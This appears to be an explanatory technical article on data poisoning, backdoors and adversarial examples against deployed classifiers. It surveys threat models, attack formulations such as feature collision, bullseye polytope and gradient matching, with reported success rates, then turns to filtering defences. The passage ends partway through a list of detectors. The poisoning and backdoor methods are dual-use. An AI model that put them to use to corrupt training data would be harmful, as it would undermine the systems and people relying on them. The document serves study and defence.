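# Defences against injected fake samples and adversarial examples in deployed classifiers

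## Two ways to attack a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, security companies use them to separate malware from harmless programs, and a car's vision system may use one to tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign. In each case, someone may gain from a wrong answer, and they can try to cause one in two ways. They can insert fabricated samples into the data the classifier learns from, which is usually called data poisoning. Once the classifier is deployed, they can instead alter an input so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though the input keeps its real meaning or function. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the attack is also known as evasion.

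Researchers began studying attacks on classifiers in the mid-2000s, well before deep learning, because of spam filters. However, a survey of twenty years of work, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), found that many recent papers date the field's beginning to 2014. Much of the current vocabulary comes from a taxonomy also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released a draft successor for comment in November 2026.

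### How a classifier learns

Developers start with samples that already carry labels: these emails are spam, those are not. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, so as to make a loss as small as possible. The loss measures how badly the model's answers fit the labels. For $n$ samples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a model $f$ with parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ for each sample, training looks for

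$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Poisoning works because the formula has no term for where a sample came from, so an attacker's sample counts as much as an expert's.

A trained classifier's parameters divide the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, separated by the decision boundary. In a filter that works from a single score, the boundary is one number. In an image classifier, it is a complicated surface in a space with a dimension for every pixel value. Poisoning changes where the boundary lies, while an adversarial example crosses it without moving it.

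### Where attackers get in

A classifier in a laboratory typically learns once, from a fixed dataset, but a deployed one often keeps learning from the traffic it sorts. Google, for instance, states that Gmail's filters learn from what users do, such as marking a message as spam or signalling that they want a sender's mail in their inbox. Spammers can open accounts and take the same actions, though a few accounts may not be enough to shift the filter.

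Scraped data is open in the same way. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) observes that many practitioners build datasets from emails they receive, files that users upload, or profiles and advertisements on the web, with nothing to keep malicious contributors out. One of its examples, a dataset of Amazon products, has about 233 million samples, too many for anyone to read.

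Attackers can also target the labels, because developers often get them from crowd workers or outside services. Developers of malware detectors, for example, commonly take labels from antivirus engines or from VirusTotal, a service that accepts files from ordinary users and runs them through many such engines. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that antivirus engines rely heavily on specific byte patterns, whereas a learned detector weighs features of the whole file. A small change to a file can therefore flip its label while barely altering the features the detector uses. The detector then trains on a false label that its developers trust.

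Periodic retraining lets attackers keep using all these channels after launch. NIST gives the example of detectors that guard industrial control systems. A plant's normal signals drift over time, so operators retrain the detector on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor during retraining can get the detector to accept signals it should flag.

An attacker can also use the live inputs, which requires no breach. A spam filter has to accept mail from strangers, including hostile ones, because its purpose is to sort that mail.

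### One filter, attacked twice

Suppose a filter gives every email a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. Its training set has 100 benign emails with a mean score of 2 and 100 malicious ones with a mean of 8. The filter sets its threshold midway between the two means, at 5. This is a simple case of loss minimisation, because each mean minimises the total squared distance to the scores in its class, and the midpoint threshold assigns each email to the nearer mean.

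An attacker has a malicious email that scores 5.5, so the filter blocks it. Suppose the attacker can get ten fabricated emails into the training set, each with a score of 20 and the label "benign". The benign mean becomes

$$\frac{100 \times 2 + 10 \times 20}{110} \approx 3.64,$$

and the threshold moves to $(3.64 + 8)/2 = 5.82$. The email scoring 5.5 now passes, and the attacker hasn't changed a word of it. Ten samples out of 210 is a little under 5% of the data. In fact six would have been enough, since they already push the threshold to 5.51.

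A benign email with a score of 20 is conspicuous, so suppose the defender discards every supposedly benign sample that scores above 5. The attacker can still submit samples that score exactly 5, but each one shifts the mean much less, so getting the same email through now takes 50 of them, more than eight times as many as before. Whether this defence is enough depends on how many samples the attacker can place.

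With clean training data and the original threshold of 5, the attacker can instead reword the email until its score falls by 0.6, to 4.9, and the classifier lets it through. This requires no access to the training data, but the attacker has to repeat the work for each new message, and the reworded email must still serve its purpose, such as selling pills or stealing a password. The poisoned threshold, by contrast, lets through every malicious email that scores between 5 and 5.82 for as long as the fabricated samples stay in the training set.

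When a filter has only one threshold, an attacker can't get the email at 5.5 through without also letting through one at 5.4. Attacks on more flexible models can be more selective. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues' survey of poisoning, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), illustrates this with street signs. Fabricated samples can tilt the whole boundary so that many stop signs are classified as speed limits, or they can leave the boundary almost unchanged and put one particular stop sign on the wrong side.

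### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

The danger of these attacks depends on the assumptions made about the attacker, which researchers call the threat model. An attack's success rate means very little without a stated threat model.

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower overall accuracy, while targeted poisoning aims to change the answer only on inputs that the attacker has chosen. Indiscriminate poisoning is easier to notice. NIST describes it as usually detectable from ordinary performance figures, and *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) makes the same point about catching it before deployment. Targeted poisoning barely changes clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, so a poisoned model can pass every routine test. In work on adversarial examples, "targeted" instead means that the attacker picks the wrong class that the model should output,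 rather than settling for any error.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. This assumption is often unrealistic, but it is the right one for testing a defence against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and may search for an adversarial example by sending repeated queries. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack avoids most or all of them. The attacker builds a substitute model, finds an attack that works on it, and reuses that attack on the real target. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning relies on transfer. This makes sense, because testing a fabricated sample on the real system would mean waiting for its owner to retrain it.

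Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they assume the attacker knows the owner's test data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes this assumption as often unrealistic, since test data tends to be proprietary, and reports that existing attacks without it were weak and often failed against deep networks.

An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence. For example, the filter above discards benign samples that score above 5. It would stop the whole attack in a test that used only samples scoring 20, but an attacker who knows the rule can get past it by submitting samples that score 5.

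The last part of the threat model is the budget. For poisoning, this is the number or share of training samples that the attacker controls. Papers usually report the share, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found it a poor basis for comparison: with the share held fixed, an attack's success can still depend strongly on the size of the dataset. For adversarial examples, the budget is the largest change the attacker may make to an input $x$ with true label $y$. Researchers usually write it as a limit $\varepsilon$ on some norm, a measure of the size of the change $\delta$, and the attacker then looks for

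$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta), y).$$

Adversarial examples leave the parameters $\theta$ fixed, whereas poisoning changes them. In image experiments a common limit is 8/255, meaning that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. The limit is small so that a person should still see the same picture. Such limits work poorly for other material, because a malware file must still run after the change and a sentence must keep its meaning, and no norm guarantees either.

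An attacker's capabilities also include any control over labels. In clean-label poisoning, every fabricated sample carries a label that looks correct to a person, so a reviewer who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. NIST uses the term more broadly, for any attack in which the attacker controls the samples but not the labels, and mentions malware labelled by outside antivirus tools. The attack that Yang and colleagues describe might qualify under NIST's definition, since antivirus engines assign the labels, but those labels are false and an analyst who examined the files could tell. The stricter definition is more useful for judging defences because it covers only attacks against which careful relabelling doesn't help.

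Nearly every experiment also uses two other measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly after a particular attack has altered them within a set budget, and it is meaningless unless both the attack and the budget are stated.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Surveys such as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) list backdoors as a third kind of poisoning, alongside indiscriminate and targeted poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a secret pattern, called the trigger, to some training samples so that the model associates the pattern with a class the attacker chooses. For example, a vision system might work normally except that it fails to detect anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol.

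Backdoor attacks differ from triggerless poisoning in that the attacker must also act after training, by putting the trigger into the input. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. In triggerless poisoning, the attacker doesn't need to change the input, so the email at 5.5 arrives exactly as its author first wrote it. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that backdoors usually work on any input with the trigger, while triggerless attacks usually aim at a single image, but they regard this as common practice in the literature rather than an essential difference. Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, in which the attacker normally fits the alteration to one input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the same backdoor trigger is meant to work on every input.

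A defender can look for a backdoor's trigger. Trigger reconstruction searches for a pattern that reliably pushes inputs into one class, and other tools screen incoming inputs for signs of a trigger. Of the six families of defence that Cinà and colleagues distinguish, these two make sense only against backdoors, and inspection of the finished model has mostly the same purpose. Without a trigger, there is no pattern to find in the model or the input. The poisoned filter is just the number 5.82, which a clean dataset could also have produced. Some methods try to repair a finished model after targeted poisoning, but most of the defence has to happen earlier, by removing suspicious training samples or by training in a way that limits how much a few samples can affect the model.

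### What different kinds of evidence are worth

Most evidence about these attacks comes from laboratory experiments. The researcher controls the data, the model and the attack, and can therefore show that the fabricated samples caused the error, but the result may not hold under other conditions. When Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran published poisoning attacks, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19% once the victim's training included randomly flipped and cropped images, which is standard practice. Experiments on defences, by contrast, tend to understate the threat. Robust accuracy is measured only against the attacks that researchers tried, so it is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack, and stronger attacks have later broken many defences.

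Proofs give a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under attack. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It guarantees nothing beyond that budget, which real attackers may exceed. Certificates also usually cover only some of the test inputs, as with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer.

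Tests on products in use avoid the doubt about whether results from artificial models apply to real ones, though the tester usually can't see inside the product and the vendor may change it soon afterwards. These tests show that an attack is possible, but NIST, which lists several successful attacks against commercial security products, adds that they did not result in attacks in the wild. Records of real incidents show what adversaries actually do, but they contain only the attacks that somebody noticed and disclosed. They can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen, and they are especially likely to miss successful targeted poisoning.

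Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a survey in which 28 organisations feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. Surveys like this are better evidence of what worries companies than of how often poisoning happens.

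## Experiments on making fabricated training samples

An attacker has to choose fabricated samples before the victim trains on them, but their value depends on the model that comes out of that training. Researchers therefore treat poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem. At the inner level, the victim minimises the ordinary training loss on data that includes the fabricated samples. At the outer level, the attacker looks for the samples that make the resulting model err as intended. For targeted poisoning, let $D$ be the clean data, $P$ the fabricated samples, $x_t$ the input that the attacker wants misclassified and $y_p$ the wrong class. The attacker tries to solve

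$$\min_{P}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta^*(P)}(x_t),\, y_p\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P} \ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker instead maximises the trained model's loss on a set of held-out samples.

For the spam filter with a single threshold, the inner level has a formula, so the attacker knows exactly how the trained model responds to a change in the samples. Ten fabricated emails with score $s$ and the label "benign" put the threshold at $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{200+10s}{110}+8\right)$. Raising all ten scores by one point therefore raises the threshold by 10/220, or about 0.045.

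A neural network has no such formula. The fabricated samples affect the attacker's loss only through $\theta^*$, which results from a long series of training steps. To get the exact gradient, the attacker would have to trace the whole series backwards. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls this intractable for deep networks. Training is also partly random, so the samples have to work on a model the attacker has never seen. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, traced back only two training steps and averaged the result over 24 partly trained models. Even so, Geiping and colleagues estimate that it takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of normal training, where an epoch is one full pass through the data.

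### Label flipping and support vector machines

The simplest attack puts false labels on ordinary samples, without any optimisation. An attacker with a single target can submit the target itself under the wrong label, and a flexible model will probably memorise it. The attacker needs some control over labels, for example by influencing antivirus engines, and anyone who checks the sample can see that its label is wrong.

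Label flipping does very little to lower the overall accuracy of neural networks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with mislabelled digits equal to 3% of the training set. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lost 1.52 percentage points of accuracy, while a convolutional network (a standard design for images) lost 0.01. Adding as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones still lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.07 points.

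In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov optimised the fabricated sample itself in an attack on a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can. Its training problem is convex, so any minimum the training finds is the best one, and the solution satisfies a known set of equations. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, they used these equations to calculate exactly how the trained model shifts when a fabricated sample shifts. This allows gradient ascent, in which the attacker works out which change to the sample would most increase the loss on held-out data, makes a small change in that direction, retrains and repeats.

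The experiments used only 100 training images of the digits 1 and 7. When Lu, Kamath and Yu re-ran the attack for the 2022 paper, it did less damage as the training set grew, even though the fabricated share stayed at 3%. The exact calculation also relies on convexity, which neural networks lack.

### Feature collision

In an image network, the layers before the last one turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer separates these features with a linear boundary. In transfer learning, a developer reuses the earlier layers of an existing network and trains only the last layer on new data. The features stay fixed, so the inner problem is simple again.

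Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited this with an attack called feature collision. The attacker picks a target $x_t$ and an ordinary base image $b$ from the class where the target should end up. With $\phi(x)$ for the features of $x$, the fabricated image is

$$\arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2.$$

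The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the target, the second keeps its pixels close to the base image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the features and a small step that moves the pixels back towards $b$. If the base image is a dog and the target is a fish, the result looks like a dog, and a careful labeller will label it as one, but its features nearly match those of that particular fish. When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary rotates to put the fabricated image on the dog side, and the model usually classifies the fish as a dog too.

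Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a dog-or-fish classifier with 900 training images per class, using each of 1,099 test images as the target in turn. One fabricated image was enough to make the classifier mislabel the target every time, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The attack was easier because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training samples, so it could fit every sample, however odd.

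The attack was much harder when the victim trained all the layers. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos and 10,000 test photos in ten classes. When they added one fabricated frog, the final boundary barely moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed, moving the frog's features back among those of the other frogs and leaving the target airplane's where they were. To keep the fabricated images' features close to the target's, the researchers used 50 different base images and laid a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, over each one. This worked about 60% of the time with a bird as the target and dogs as the base images. The attack succeeded more often on unusual targets, with a 70% success rate on the 50 airplanes that the clean model classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% on random ones.

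### Bullseye polytope

Feature collision also requires the victim's own feature extractor, because the two images' features may not coincide in another network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced the convex polytope attack to address this. The attacker makes several fabricated images whose features surround the target's in several substitute networks at once. If a linear classifier puts all the surrounding points in one class, it must also put everything between them, including the target, in that class.

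Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that this search has no reason to continue once the target is just inside the surrounded region. A slightly different network may then leave it outside. Their version aims for the centre. Suppose the attacker makes $k$ fabricated images and has $m$ substitute networks. For network $i$, let $t_i$ be the target's features and $c_i$ the average of the fabricated images' features. The attack minimises

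$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\|c_i - t_i\|^2}{\|t_i\|^2}$$

within a limit on the change to each pixel. Giving every image the same weight, $1/k$, also removes the slowest part of the older computation, which took about 17 GPU-hours to produce five images. Aghakhani and colleagues report that the new attack was 12 times as fast and, when the victim retrained all layers, raised the success rate by 26.75% on average.

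They also considered an attacker who doesn't know which photo of an object the classifier will see. When they used several photos of the object to make the fabricated images, the attack worked on 49.56% of new photos of it, an improvement of over 16% on using a single photo.

### Gradient matching

Attacks on features work well when the victim keeps those features mostly fixed. Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on networks trained from scratch. They started from a crude attack that submits the target with the wrong label. Each training step on that sample would follow its gradient, which makes the wrong answer more likely. Their method, gradient matching, looks for correctly labelled, ordinary-looking images whose combined gradient points in the same direction.

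Write $g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x_t), y_p)$ for the gradient that the attacker wants and $g_P = \sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$ for the one that the fabricated images supply, where $\delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$. The attacker minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_P\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the objective reaches zero when they point in the same direction. The objective ignores the gradients' lengths because these vary greatly during training.

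The attacker takes one network trained on clean data and freezes its parameters. They choose some training images from class $y_p$, add small random changes, and adjust the changes step by step to lower the objective, cutting back any that exceed the pixel limit. Before each step they shift, crop or flip the images at random, since the victim will probably do the same. They repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. The method takes little compute because they never have to retrain a model on the fabricated images.

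Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the victim's training steps are small enough, each step that lowers the training loss also lowers the attacker's loss. However, the attack aligns the gradients at only one setting of the parameters, and a network trained from scratch passes through many others, so whether the alignment lasts has to be tested. They found that on ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, the alignment stayed positive on average throughout training.

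Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data fabricated and pixel changes limited to 16/255. MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5%, and the bullseye and feature-collision objectives in less than 4% each. Preparing for the victim's random crops and flips raised the success rate from 32.5% to 91.25%. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, altering 0.05% of them by at most 8/255 succeeded in 80% of attempts. These rates come from only ten target cases with eight trained models each, so some of them are imprecise. The 32.5% rate, for example, has a standard error of about 12 points.

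### Lowering accuracy across the board

Indiscriminate poisoning is harder than targeted poisoning because it has to cause hundreds of misclassifications instead of one. For most of those inputs, the clean data also contains plenty of evidence for the correct label.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes an attack that uses a second network to turn ordinary images into fabricated ones. The attacker trains this network with an estimate of how the victim's parameters will respond. It can then produce thousands of samples in one pass, whereas older attacks made them one by one. The paper reports that adding 3% fabricated samples, about 1,050 images, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 89.41%. Gradient matching used roughly half as many images in its 1% tests. On MNIST, the new attack lowered the convolutional network's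 accuracy by 1.11 points, while an older attack had lowered it by 0.09 points after 2,153 hours of computation.

The same researchers then asked whether these modest results came from weak attacks or from a real limit. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked backwards from the damage. They corrupted a trained model's parameters directly until it performed badly, and then searched for samples that would lead ordinary training to those parameters. Training can only settle where the total gradient is zero, so the fabricated samples have to cancel the gradient of the clean data:

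$$g(D) + \varepsilon\, g(P) = 0.$$

Here $g(D)$ and $g(P)$ are the average gradients of the clean and fabricated samples at the chosen parameters, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of fabricated samples per clean one.

The equation helps to explain the difference in budgets. When a model gets many clean samples wrong, the clean data produce a large gradient that would move it back towards accuracy. The usual classification losses limit the opposing gradient from each fabricated sample, so cancelling a large clean gradient takes many of them. A model that errs on a single test image can still fit the clean data almost perfectly, so there is little clean gradient to cancel.

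This attack, gradient cancelling, lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points at a 3% budget, so the earlier attacks had indeed been weak. Larger budgets added little, with drops of 16.40 points at 10% and 18.33 points with one fabricated image for every clean one. Some of the fabricated images also had values outside the range found in clean data, which a victim could easily check for. In the MNIST tests, keeping the values within that range reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop at a 3% budget from 9.55 points to 5.87.

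### A common benchmark

Until 2021, researchers mostly tested each new attack under conditions they chose themselves. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that several of these conditions favoured the attacker. The original feature-collision experiments largely used images of frogs and airplanes, and those for convex polytope used only one pair of classes. In both cases, the victim fine-tuned the network on data already used to train it, which isn't how transfer learning normally works. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly altered, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

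Other realistic changes also weakened the attacks, besides the random cropping and flipping of training images described in the previous section. The success rates of feature collision and convex polytope both fell below 20% when the victim used a different network design from the attacker's. Mirroring the target photo left to right cut feature collision's success rate to 7%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran the attacks under uniform conditions, with random targets and a pixel limit of 8/255. The attacker controlled 1% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 250 images on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives success rates in per cent for the four triggerless attacks. "Known" means that the victim used the same feature extractor the attacker had.

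| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, known | CIFAR-10, transfer, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer, known | TinyImageNet, transfer, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.33 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
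| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26.0 | not tested | not tested | 32.0 |

Feature collision and convex polytope had scored 92% and 88% under their original conditions. Bullseye polytope remained very strong when the attacker had the right feature extractor, but it rarely worked otherwise. In the last column, it succeeded in 11 of only 25 trials and gradient matching in 8, which is weak evidence that it is the better attack.

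Gradient matching was the only attack that worked with any regularity on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. Its 26% success rate is far below the 90% in the original experiments, but the limit on pixel changes was half as large and the figure is an average over three network designs. When Geiping and colleagues ran this benchmark themselves, using a ResNet-18 to make the images, the attack had a success rate of 45% on ResNet-18 but 8% on VGG11, an older design. Making the images with a mixture of designs that included VGG11 raised the VGG11 rate to 35%.

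### Which images are easy to poison

Success rates may vary widely between the images behind the benchmark's 26% average. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They used gradient matching to fabricate 1% of CIFAR-10 and tried to get each of 100 airplane photos classified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials for each pair of photo and class. The attack succeeded in 78.94% of trials on average. It succeeded every time for 58.67% of the pairs, but in under 40% of trials for 17.44% of them. The average is much higher than in the benchmark, but here the victim always used the model design that the attacker had prepared for.

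Xu and colleagues propose four measures of how hard an image is to poison, none of which requires running an attack. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is how consistently a model classifies an image correctly while it trains on clean data. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 models for 40 epochs each and calculated the share of the 4,000 predictions for each image that were correct. The dominant prediction score is the share that match the class the models predicted most often, so it works on images without labels.

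The other two measures depend on the attacker's chosen class. The poisoning distance is the size of the smallest single gradient step on the parameters that makes a clean model give the wrong answer. The fourth measure is a lower bound on the budget, from a theorem in the 2023 paper on gradient cancelling. For single CIFAR-10 images, these bounds averaged between 0.04% and 0.34% of the clean data. For the ResNet-18 that lost 21.69 points, Lu and colleagues calculated 129%. Their version of the formula gives values about four times as high, but the gap is still roughly a hundredfold after accounting for this.

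The attack succeeded much more often on images with very low EPA than on those with very high EPA. Among airplanes, it succeeded 93.83% of the time on the 50 images with the lowest EPA and 47.28% of the time on the 50 with the highest. A test by Xu and colleagues partly answers the objection that clean models often misclassify low-EPA images anyway, so the attacker may only be replacing one wrong answer with another. In this test, the attacker tried to get airplanes classified as birds, using only images that the finished clean model classified correctly with over 98% confidence. The success rate was still 90.5% for those with lower EPA, compared with 46.8% for those with the highest.

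Except at extreme values, EPA is a poor predictor of how hard an image is to poison. Across 200 randomly chosen airplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. On TinyImageNet it failed to predict difficulty at all, and in one comparison the images with the lowest EPA were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect this happened because the models had too few samples per class to learn stably.

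A defender could use these measures to rank important inputs and give the most vulnerable ones extra protection, such as human review or a check on whether several models agree. EPA requires training data that the defender already trusts, so it would help mainly before adding data from less reliable sources. Poisoning distance requires only a clean model, and Xu and colleagues could compute it for all nine wrong classes in 1.3 seconds per image.

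Xu and colleagues also want researchers to report success rates on the hardest images, which they regard as the worst case. This is the right test for an attacker who must get one particular image misclassified. An attacker who can choose among many targets will choose an easy one, so the defender's worst case is the 58.67% of pairs on which the attack never failed.

### What the attacker is assumed to know

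Most of these experiments give the attacker a lot of information. In Xu and colleagues' study, the attacker knows the clean training data, the network design, the training recipe and the exact target image. In the indiscriminate attack of 2022, the attacker knows the first three. Aghakhani and colleagues' attacker knows the data used to train the victim's feature extractor, though they also tested attackers who knew less. Shafahi and colleagues' attacker does not know the training data but fully knows the network and its parameters, which is plausible when a developer builds on a public model. Geiping and colleagues' attacker knows the network design but not the random choices made in training.

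An outsider would have to guess much of this, and the low scores against unknown networks suggest that guessing wrong is costly.

The targeted experiments also tend to let the attacker replace clean images with altered versions. A real outsider can usually only add samples, so the clean originals stay in the training set. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that replacement makes the attack notably easier.

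## Experiments on filtering and outweighing fabricated samples

A defender can filter the data before training. In the spam example, a filter that drops benign-labelled emails scoring more than 3 away from the benign mean of 2 removes the fabricated ones at 20 but not those at 5. Ten fabricated emails at 5 still raise the benign mean to 2.27 and the threshold to 5.14, but the filter limits the damage enough that the classifier blocks the email scoring 5.5.

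This assumes that the defender knows the clean mean. A defender who has to compute it from untrusted data has a further problem, because the surviving samples also shift the centre of the filter. If $m$ fabricated emails sit exactly on the filter's edge, the benign mean $\mu$ satisfies

$$\mu = \frac{200 + m(\mu+3)}{100+m}, \quad\text{so}\quad \mu = 2 + 0.03m,$$

and the threshold is $5 + 0.015m$. Ten emails now move it to 5.15, hardly further than before. But 34 are enough to let the email at 5.5 through, compared with 50 when the centre was fixed.

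### What each filter assumes

Real samples have many features, so a filter needs some measure of how odd a sample is. A sphere filter uses the distance from the sample $x$ to the mean $\mu_y$ of its class. A slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class means:

$$s_{\text{sphere}} = \|x-\mu_y\|, \qquad s_{\text{slab}} = \left|(\mu_{1}-\mu_{-1})^\top (x-\mu_y)\right|.$$

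The defender drops the samples with the highest scores. Both filters assume that a sample must lie far from its class to do damage, and the slab filter also assumes that only one direction matters.

A loss filter trains a model on all the data and discards the samples that the model fits worst. This works only if the fabricated samples are harder to fit than the clean ones, even after the model has trained on both.

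Spectral filters detect unusual directions in the data. One kind drops samples that lie far from a low-dimensional subspace, on the assumption that clean samples lie close to it. Another finds the direction in which the samples' features vary most and drops the samples furthest along it. This works if the fabricated samples share a trait that accounts for much of the variation.

The simplest nearest-neighbour filter drops isolated samples. Deep k-NN instead finds each sample's $k$ nearest neighbours in a neural network's feature space and drops the sample if its label differs from their most common label. This suits feature-collision attacks, which place an image labelled "dog" among correctly labelled fish in that space. The filter fails if the neighbours' labels are wrong too, or if fabricated samples outnumber clean ones in that neighbourhood.

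### Samples built to pass the filters

Many early poisoning attacks were designed without considering filters. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that none of the existing attacks they tried could get past simple filters, and then designed attacks that could. They attacked linear support vector machines trained on two-class datasets, adding fabricated samples equal to at most 3% of the clean data. The defender dropped the most anomalous 5% of each class. They ran five filters separately (sphere, slab, loss, subspace and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour) and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error substantially against all of them.

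Koh and colleagues first tried placing the fabricated samples close together. A sample with several near-copies beside it isn't isolated, so it passes the nearest-neighbour filter. Clustering also helps against the loss filter, because a model that fits one of the samples fits them all, and against the subspace filter, because the subspace shifts to include them. They proved that clustering needn't weaken the attack. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, two distinct points, one per class and repeated as needed, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. The proof assumes that the region of points the filter accepts is convex and fixed. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

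Clustering the fake samples doesn't get them past the sphere and slab filters, because at 3% of the data they can barely move a class mean. The attacker instead treats the filters' limits as constraints and searches within them for the most damaging samples. The fastest version of this attack works much like gradient cancelling. It reached 17% error on the Enron spam dataset in 27 seconds, while a direct gradient search took 286 minutes.

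The strongest attack raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% with a 3% budget, or about 124 fabricated emails added to 4,137 clean ones. On IMDB film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues' gradient search raised the error on a dog-or-fish dataset from 1% to 8%, but had almost no effect on handwritten 1s and 7s, where an earlier proof had shown that the sphere and slab filters together are enough at small budgets. They suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate.

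A 3% budget can produce a rise of 21 points because training doesn't directly minimise the number of errors. If it did, the attacker could add only about 3 points of error on the training data. But that count is hard to minimise, so training uses a smoother loss that, for a support vector machine, keeps growing as a sample moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary. One badly placed sample can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones. The sphere filter was essential in these tests because, without a limit on distance, an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab and loss filters each reduced the damage by a few points on some datasets. The nearest-neighbour and subspace filters added nothing.

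The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Knowing the training procedure helped the attacker, since the loss filter became much more effective when the defender used a different loss function or stopped training after one pass through the data. The fabricated samples had to pass only automatic checks, so an email's word counts didn't have to form a sentence, and a person might have noticed the wrong label. The results show that these filters can't be relied on to protect linear models, but they don't establish how well similar attacks would work on neural networks.

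### Beta poisoning and its detectors

Other detectors target one particular attack. Cinà, Vascon and others proposed Beta poisoning in 2021 as a way to avoid the costly two-level optimisation. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, explain how it works. The attacker takes several real samples $x_i$ from one class, such as handwritten 4s, and blends them into a new one:

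$$x_p = \sum_i \beta_i x_i.$$

The attacker adjusts the weights $\beta_i$ to make the blend as typical of the 4s as possible, according to a smoothed estimate of their distribution, and then labels it a 6. With enough such samples, no straight boundary can separate the two classes.

Blends of typical samples tend to end up close together, near the mean of the class they imitate. Gulciftci and Gursoy based four detectors on this:

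- The first flags a sample if its average distance to the nearest tenth of the dataset is unusually small, which reverses the usual rule that isolated samples are suspicious.
- The second flags any "6" within a set distance of the mean of the 4s.
- The third sorts the 6s into groups by that same distance and flags the closest group.
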